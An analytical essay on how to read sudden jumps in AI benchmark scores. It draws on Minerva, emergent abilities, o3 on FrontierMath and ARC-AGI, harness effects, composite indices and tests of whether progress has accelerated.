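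Secrecy explains little of the Minerva jump. The training text included web pages collected in January 2022, and the largest model's further training took 29 days, so Google can't have had the 50.3% MATH score for more than about four months before announcing it. GPT-4 didn't hold a higher, unpublished MATH record before its release either, at least by its basic score, which was still below Minerva's.

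Companies still hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and in June it launched a model of the same class for general use. OpenAI has published mathematical proofs from an internal model. A company can still publish a restricted model's scores, but outsiders can't run the model on benchmarks that the company left out. Lewkowycz and colleagues discovered what davinci-002 could do by running it on a benchmark that OpenAI had left out.

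Stale records should be less common for publicly available models than they were in 2022. Outside organisations now run many benchmarks themselves and collect the results, as Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes. The essay also warns that choices made at every stage of testing can change the score, so results from different testers are hard to compare. A small rise in a record collected from several testers may come from such choices.

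### Why some records rise more smoothly than the technology

Researchers' incentives may, on the other hand, make jumps smaller. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that researchers want to report a new record and stop improving their score once they have one. A big advance then shows up as a small step, and the rest of its benefit appears gradually as later teams raise the score just enough to set new records.

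Greenblatt's example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training so that the network learns faster. Greenblatt considers it a relatively large advance, and thinks that removing it from current image models would hurt them badly even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it in 2015 lowered the best error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. (The error rate is the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the system's five guesses.)

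The dates don't fit this explanation well. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which reported the 4.94%, appeared on 6 February 2015, and the batch normalization paper followed on 11 February, which left very little time to aim at a new target. For most of the work, the score to beat was probably the 6.66% of the 2014 competition winner, and batch normalization reduced that error rate by 28%. The improvement looks tiny because another team published first. The batch normalization team revised its paper until 2 March, so a late adjustment is possible, but the example is better evidence that competition splits large improvements into smaller ones than that researchers stop early.

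ImageNet's error rate also didn't reflect part of the advance, because it doesn't measure training time. With batch normalization, a leading image model reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

Greenblatt acknowledges that researchers may go well past the record when doing so is easy, and thinks this happened with residual networks, another advance in image recognition. It also happened with Minerva, whose smallest model scored 14.1% with a single answer per problem, twice the published record. A team that wanted only the record would not have needed the largest model or the voting.

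Greenblatt concludes that if smooth curves partly reflect what researchers are rewarded for, they are weak evidence that AI will progress smoothly in a future with much more investment and different incentives. One of several readers who replied objected to the choice of ImageNet as the benchmark, arguing that small differences in score no longer meant much, because scores were near the ceiling and some labels were wrong, and that the real progress was happening elsewhere. Another agreed that incentives put more points on the curve, but did not think this would prevent a sudden advance just before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

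In a third reply, a commenter questioned whether the incentives would be any different, expecting that many people would also be working hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology in the years before such a system. The first aeroplane to fly more than a few kilometres was a sudden advance, while airliners now improve only modestly from year to year. On this view, progress should be as smooth as it is on benchmarks, unless companies suddenly start spending far more. A commenter answered that heavy investment does not guarantee that researchers make discoveries in order of difficulty. A simple idea with a large effect could still turn up late, though this commenter was unsure how likely that was and thought that most well-funded fields seem to be searched efficiently.

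## How scoring turns gradual improvement into a sudden rise

A benchmark score can stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly, even if researchers test every new model promptly and publish every result. Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a model can improve a lot before its score rises.

### Ten steps and one mark

Suppose every problem on a test takes ten steps, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent (success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another), it solves a share p¹⁰ of the problems.

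| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a problem takes ten independent steps and a model must get every step right, raising its accuracy per step from 50% to 80% adds less than 11 points to its score. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49 points, more than Minerva's entire gain on MATH. Converting accuracy to log-odds doesn't remove the effect, since the second improvement is 1.6 in log-odds for a single step but 2.5 for the whole problem. The rise is steeper for problems with more steps.

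Real steps are rarely independent. For a single problem, the product is still exact if each probability is the chance of getting a step right after all the earlier ones have gone right. It can be wrong when the probabilities are averaged over different problems. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right on half of the problems and 65% on the other half. The average is 80%, but the model solves 60% of the first half and 1% of the second, so it scores 31% instead of the 11% it would get with 80% accuracy on every problem. If the two figures later improve to 99% and 91%, the average rises to 95% and the score to 65%. The rise from 31% to 65% is much gentler than the rise from 11% to 60% that the same averages would produce if accuracy were equal on every problem. In the extreme case, a model gets every step right on 80% of the problems and every step wrong on the rest. Its score is then 80%, the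 same as its accuracy per step, so scoring whole problems no longer makes gradual improvement look sudden.

Length can also make the individual steps harder. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that the largest Minerva model got over 80% of 10-digit additions right, but over 20% of 18-digit ones. A score of 80% on ten digits implies about 97.8% accuracy per digit, and at that rate the model would have got 67% of the 18-digit sums right. It apparently made several times as many mistakes per digit in the longer sums.

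### Problems of similar difficulty

A test can also rise suddenly because its problems are all about equally hard. Designers of school and university exams describe this with item response theory, whose standard formula for the chance that a test-taker solves a problem is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The number a sets how quickly that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The log-odds are a(θ − b), so they rise linearly with ability.

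Suppose a = 4 and the best model's ability rises by 1 unit a year. On one test every problem has difficulty 3, while on another the difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 6.

| Year (and ability θ) | All problems at difficulty 3 | Difficulties spread from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 83% |

The same models take a year and a half to go from 5% to 95% on the first test and more than five and a half years on the second. On a log-odds scale, the first test's rise would be a straight line. But nobody could see the start of that line, because a model with a 0.03% chance of solving each problem will most likely score zero on a 500-problem test.

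A score of zero also doesn't show how far away the rise is. In year 1, problems of difficulty 3 and difficulty 10 look the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they fitted the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single problems, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. (Composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index use the same method.) They note that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much more capable. They also suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because nearly all the scores so far lie on the flat part of the curve.

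The formula shows that steady growth in ability is enough to produce a sudden rise in scores. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether ability actually grew steadily in particular cases, which the formula can't establish.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so its arrival can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier papers. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

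Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain the sudden rises. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they called scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because similar rises appear on tasks where the model only has to choose between options. The loss also did not predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

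Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the choice of metric creates the effect. Their mathematical model is the ten-step example with tokens in place of steps. They concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but find that the model still matches the general shape of the published curves.

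Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy rose abruptly with model size on answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems, which showed that even the smallest model was doing better than chance. A small test can easily miss this. A model with 30% accuracy per digit gets a five-digit answer right 0.24% of the time, so it will probably score zero on 100 problems.

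"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" attributes sudden rises on multiple-choice tasks to a threshold in the scoring. The model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a fail into a pass. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When the paper used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had improved abruptly, the abrupt rises disappeared. However, a threshold only makes the overall score jump if many questions cross it at about the same time, which again requires questions of similar difficulty.

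Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two marking rules, exact match and this multiple-choice rule. This is weaker evidence than it seems without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules, because a widely used rule will account for more of the claimed abilities even if it doesn't cause them.

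Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object to the Brier score. Two models that have learned nothing about a set of four-option questions can still get different Brier scores, where lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on the same option averages 1.5, adding up the squared errors over all four options, while one that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement among small models could come from learning to spread their probability across the options.

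Du and colleagues trained their own models, including ones with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predicted ordinary text, instead of by size. They concluded that an ability appears once this loss falls to a certain threshold, and that the threshold remains even with continuous metrics. If they are right, a better metric won't always give early warning, but forecasters could also track pretraining loss, which is known to fall predictably as models grow.

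*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks for which it finds the metric explanation inadequate, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as emergent. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next, and according to the survey, the gap had to be 100 times that change. Scores of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 60% look like a clear sudden rise, but their ratio is only 59.

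*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring and looks for abrupt changes in continuous measurements instead. It reports that several of these, including word length and vocabulary, shift abruptly at the same point. This is some evidence that a model can really reorganise itself in a short time. However, the study covers only very small models and statistics of their text, and jumps in benchmark scores may be unrelated to such reorganisation.

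Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have the better case on arithmetic, where they could rescore the models' actual outputs. Elsewhere the matter is less settled, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what it means to master a task. Somebody who needs the result of a sum has little use for an answer with four correct digits out of five. A smooth metric may be better for forecasting, but the jump in correct answers still matters to people who rely on those answers.

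### Minerva at three sizes

The smallest Minerva model scored 14.1% on MATH with a single answer per problem, about two fifths of the largest model's score. If only a very large model could solve MATH problems, the two smaller models should have scored close to zero. The original PaLM models also improved gradually with size. MATH contains problems of varying difficulty, which tends to make scores rise more gradually as models grow.

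Marking only the final answer could still have magnified the effect of further training. Suppose mistakes occur at random and any one of them makes the final answer wrong. If a solution contains λ mistakes on average, the score is e^(−λ), so λ = −ln(score). This is the ten-step model extended to many steps, and it can be used without knowing the number of steps. The table gives λ for the single-answer scores.

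| Parameters | Mistakes per solution, PaLM | Mistakes per solution, Minerva | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 times |
| 62 billion | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| 540 billion | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 times |

By this estimate, further training cut the number of mistakes by slightly more than half at every model size, which nearly quadrupled the largest model's score. The figures are rough because they treat all MATH problems as equally hard. But more than halving a model's mistakes with one round of further training is a large improvement by any measure, so the scoring exaggerated this part of the jump but did not create it.

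Majority voting produced most of the remaining improvement, without changing the number of mistakes in each solution. It has its own threshold, because the correct answer wins only when it is more common than any wrong answer. Wei and colleagues list voting as an emergent technique that began to help LaMDA at 68 billion parameters, but it clearly helped Minerva at 8 billion. The size at which a technique starts to work evidently depends on the training text, as Wei and colleagues expected.

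### A simulated network that went from never to always

A more recent result fits the scoring explanation better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest network so far, while its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. There were 11 such runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. The institute had spent five months building the network and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

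The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards and no security staff were defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the item model, the error lowered the difficulty b. It probably doesn't explain why one model succeeded where another failed, but GPT-6 Astra might not have had a perfect record from the intended starting point. Even eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. Thesis9 also reports the institute's remark that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

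Other tests of the same two models found a big improvement, but not from never succeeding to always succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, the rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

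The item model explains the contrast. The gain on CyScenarioBench is about 1.4 in log-odds, which would only raise a 5% success rate to 17%. But that gain is an average over scenarios of different difficulty, and averaging flattens the curve. A single network is a benchmark with one problem, so its curve isn't flattened this way. If the network's difficulty falls between the abilities of two successive models, the success rate will jump from near 0% to near 100%.

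Counting completed steps can reveal progress that counting only full completions misses. An earlier network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The rate of full completions rose from 0% to 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%.

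The steps were probably not equally hard, however. If they were, and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% chance of success per step, and the model should have finished about 22% of its runs. The same calculation gives 46% for Mythos Preview. Both models finished less often than predicted. With ten runs each, the shortfall could be chance (at a 22% rate, ten straight failures happen about 9% of the time), but it could also mean that a few late steps were much harder than the others. If so, even the step count would jump whenever a new model got past one of the hard steps.

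## Jumps that came with a new method, and whether the wider trend moved

A new method that breaks a record may have improved AI systems almost entirely on that one benchmark. It may also have produced a one-time gain across most benchmarks, with progress then continuing at its old pace, or it may have made progress itself faster. A single new score is compatible with all three possibilities, so distinguishing them requires later results on the same benchmark and on others.

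Suppose AI systems in general had been improving by b units a month on some scale. A new method adds s units at once and multiplies the monthly pace by k. After t months, the systems are ahead of the old trend by

s/b + (k − 1)t months.

The table gives this lead, as measured on other benchmarks, for three simple cases.

| Months after the jump | Only one benchmark moved | General level rose once, by six months' worth | Pace doubled |
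|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 0 | 6 | 24 |

Half a year after the jump, scores can be the same distance ahead of the old trend whether their general level rose once or the pace of improvement doubled. A later measurement would show whether the lead is growing. The lead can also disappear if the new method only brought forward an improvement that was about to come anyway.

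### AlexNet

The best entry in the ImageNet competition got 28.2% of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts tried three scales for expressing that improvement in years of earlier progress: the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. The researchers found the last two more plausible, since cutting errors from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%.

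The last column below repeats the calculation with one invented change, a 2010 winner that got 26.8% wrong instead of 28.2%.

| Scale | AlexNet's lead over the trend | Lead if the 2010 error had been 26.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 8 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 11 years |
| 1 / error rate | 6 years | 14 years |

If the 2010 winner had been only 1.4 percentage points better, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year threshold on both scales that AI Impacts preferred. Its researchers call the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous.

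Progress on ImageNet seems to have sped up from 2012, the year AlexNet won. The winning error rate fell by 9% in relative terms from 2010 to 2011, by 36% in AlexNet's year, and by an average of 36% a year after that, reaching 6.66% in 2014. AlexNet's step was therefore about the size of an ordinary year in the period that followed. A measure of discontinuity can't detect this change of pace, because it compares a step only with the years before it. We can't tell how much the pace changed, because the earlier pace comes from a single interval. ImageNet alone also can't separate the effect of a better method from that of the extra effort researchers put into neural networks once AlexNet had won.

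### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. One of its two standout scores was on FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The best score before o3 was 2.0%, and Epoch AI, which makes the benchmark, puts the score after o3 at 24%. This gain of 22 percentage points is half of Minerva's gain on MATH, but measured in log-odds it is 2.7, slightly larger than Minerva's.

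OpenAI ran this test itself. BusinessGhana reports that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said during the announcement that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that when OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it independently and got about 10%. A rise from 2% to 10% is still 1.7 in log-odds, but 8 percentage points instead of 22.

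Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more compute or better supporting software, and it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The model was also different. Nobody has published how much each of these contributed.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and had access to most of the solutions. On the main set, a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of those that Epoch AI had held back. On Tier 4, a smaller set of the hardest problems, it solved 25% of the accessible ones and 55% of the others. The differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* treats neither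 as statistically significant. Leaked solutions are therefore unlikely to explain that model's scores, but the comparison doesn't cover the o3 of December 2024.

The record kept rising after o3, reaching 40.7% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 50% on the main set and 38% on Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable. On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that model, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in late September. Epoch AI has since assembled a benchmark of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026.

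### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that most people find easy. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that general-purpose language models had taken four years to get from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o). The preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

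Programs that tried out large numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, so the 5% was never the record. By December 2024, a combination of entries to ARC Prize's contest had scored 81% on a different private set. These programs could only solve ARC puzzles. General-purpose models' scores on the test jumped, but the best score by any method rose far less.

The amount of compute was enormous even in the cheaper setting.

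| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |

ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gave $200 and $20,000. Both estimates use the same token counts, but ARC Prize changed the price per token it assumed. A person charges about $5 per puzzle.

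The extra compute halved o3's errors, adding 0.8 in log-odds. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 at the lower setting was 4.1, so running o3 for longer explains only a small part of the total gain. Some of the 4.1 may come from o3's training data, which included 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training to compare it with.

ARC Prize then tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and reported the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said this was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less test-time compute and no direct training on the puzzles. At high reasoning effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the puzzles it finished first tended to be the easy ones, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

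Even a score of 53% is 3.1 higher in log-odds than GPT-4o's, a larger rise than Minerva's. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. o3's gain may have been specific to the first set of puzzles, or the second set may have been too hard to show the gain.

Later models did well on both sets. The table collects the scores before and after o3.

| Benchmark | Before o3 | Preview of o3 | Released o3 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
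|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | about 10% | 97.6% (corrected Tier 4) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7% to 87.5% | 41% to 53% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | | | under 3% | 95.0% |

### A jump from the software around the model

The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. According to R&D World, the early leader, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "step-function change".

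That score depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. With a harness that also preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web credited the harness for the score in an article titled *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A result from the Strands Agents team, which develops its own harness, gives that view some support. Claude Opus 5, an older model, went from 30.16% to 99.95% when the team ran it with their software.

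The title overstates the case, because Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness is still twice Opus 5's listed score. But the Strands result means a large part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 could have been achieved before Astra existed, much as davinci-002 could have raised the MATH record before Minerva. The jump from 30% to 99.9% is therefore a badly misleading measure of one model's superiority over another.

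### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A composite index can show whether a jump went beyond one benchmark. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks, giving each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together.

Three models and two benchmarks are enough to see how the links work. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and nobody has tried it on the hard one. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A new model scores 73% on the hard one, and nobody has bothered with the easy one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, differences in ability are differences in log-odds:

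- On the easy benchmark, 50% is 0 and 88% is 2, so the middle model is 2 units above the old one.
- On the hard benchmark, 27% is −1 and 73% is +1, so the new model is 2 units above the middle one.

The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although the two were never scored on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues do this for all their models and benchmarks at once, by finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. They leave out models with three scores or fewer, which would link the benchmarks only weakly. They set the zero point and the size of the unit by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

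On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an ability of 1.81, and the version of o3 released ten months later has 2.51. Before progress sped up in 2024, the best models had been gaining about 0.35 units a year. At that rate, the 0.70-unit difference would have taken two years. The released o3 was therefore about 14 months ahead of the old trend across many benchmarks, so the gains from reasoning models were not limited to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI.

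Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. Their best-fitting line bends in April 2024, when its slope rises from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a factor of 1.95. They had set a threshold of 2, so by their own criterion they did not detect an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The April date is also a slightly poor match for the arrival of reasoning models, the first of which came out several months later.

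A single overall score hides differences between areas. Claude models do better on a major programming benchmark than their general ability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. Lee gives a more recent example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's own composite. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. The overall score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two equally hard halves would double its weight without adding any new results.

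### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took up the question with four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the hardest MATH problems
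- a similar index for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that a model solves by writing code

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. One was a single straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows for a sudden step as well as a new slope. A third could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five steepened over time in different ways, the most extreme being a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date.

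A flexible curve will always fit past data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the curve's error over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that kept only record-setting models and another that kept only the main numbered releases of three companies. The conclusions stayed broadly the same.

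On the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. In the formula at the start of this section, k is between 2 and 3, so each year at the new pace puts models another 12 to 24 months ahead of the old trend.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training them for those conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily go unnoticed.

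The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. AI companies were deliberately working on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Gains in these areas are therefore probably very weak evidence about tasks such as writing or negotiation. The three measures also overlap, since FrontierMath is used in both the mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

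Epoch AI is cautious about the cause because reasoning models arrived within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of test-time compute, and the data can't separate their effects. Several of the steepening curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines. This matters a lot for extrapolation, because the two lines imply a faster but constant pace from now on, while the curves imply a pace that keeps increasing. Testing on later data also doesn't remove all hindsight. Epoch AI included a separate line for reasoning models because people had already noticed the change.

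Results since April allow a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, released about 13 months after that, scores 166. Scores rose 1.4 points a month in the first period and 1.2 in the second, so by September 2026 the faster pace had roughly held and had not obviously increased again. Three models are thin evidence, and an index like this changes slightly whenever new scores are added.

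### Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D modelling, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, traces the early scores, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest ones.

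| Best system so far | Date | Score | Step in points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | before November 2026 | 21.3% | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 20.0 | 1.0 |

Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the previous best score, with GPT-6 Astra just behind Opus 5.5 at 20.8%. In points, its gain is more than half of all progress on the benchmark. The July gain was larger in log-odds, but the harness also changed then, with a second agent now playing a demanding client and sending work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times what the other models got. The testers had to stop after 218 projects, though Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the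 rest.

Anthropic published the November result at the model's launch, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table there also gives percentage scores for Fable 5.2 itself on ten other benchmarks. Fable 5.2 leads the best other model listed by 25.5 points on a robotics simulation and by 20.0 on the Remote Labor Index. Its median lead across all eleven benchmarks is only 4.4 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of it on one test of business workflows. So far this looks like a large advance on a couple of benchmarks and a modest one overall.

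However, the answer depends on which models are compared. Fable 5.2 has a median lead of 16.7 points over its direct predecessor, Fable 5.1, which on its own looks like a broad jump. But Opus 5.5 and competing models had already made much of that progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, though a model can improve a great deal on real work and still fall short of a fixed standard.

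### Claude Mythos Preview and seven months

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws (turning a known weakness into a working attack). It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding the flaws.

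Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is a big step in a field where a model may lead for only a few months. The jump does not seem to have been limited to hacking. *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's own test report, says that Mythos Preview had the best score on every evaluation in that part, often by a wide margin. These evaluations covered programming, mathematics and long documents, among other things. The gains remained after Anthropic filtered out programming problems that the model might have memorised.

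Results from later models suggest that the ability to exploit flaws kept rising quickly. OpenAI built a test from vulnerabilities that became known between June and August 2026, so that older training data could not contain them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra on 39.0%, a rise of 2.4 in log-odds. Mythos Preview has no published score on that test. Telling whether its seven-month lead was a single jump or the start of a faster trend would require scores on the same test for Mythos Preview and the models released just before and after it.

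## How often large jumps happen

Roughly one in every fifty improvements to a benchmark record should be about ten times the usual size. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) made this estimate in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* by fitting a statistical model to records set by November 2021. The data cover short histories and old systems, but the estimate is precise enough to show how unusual Minerva was.

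### The shapes of record curves

Ott and colleagues identified their three patterns of progress by sorting record curves by shape. They took every score history with at least five results over a year or more, which gave 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several scoring rules. They then grouped similar curves using a self-organising map, a type of neural network.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
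|---|---|---|
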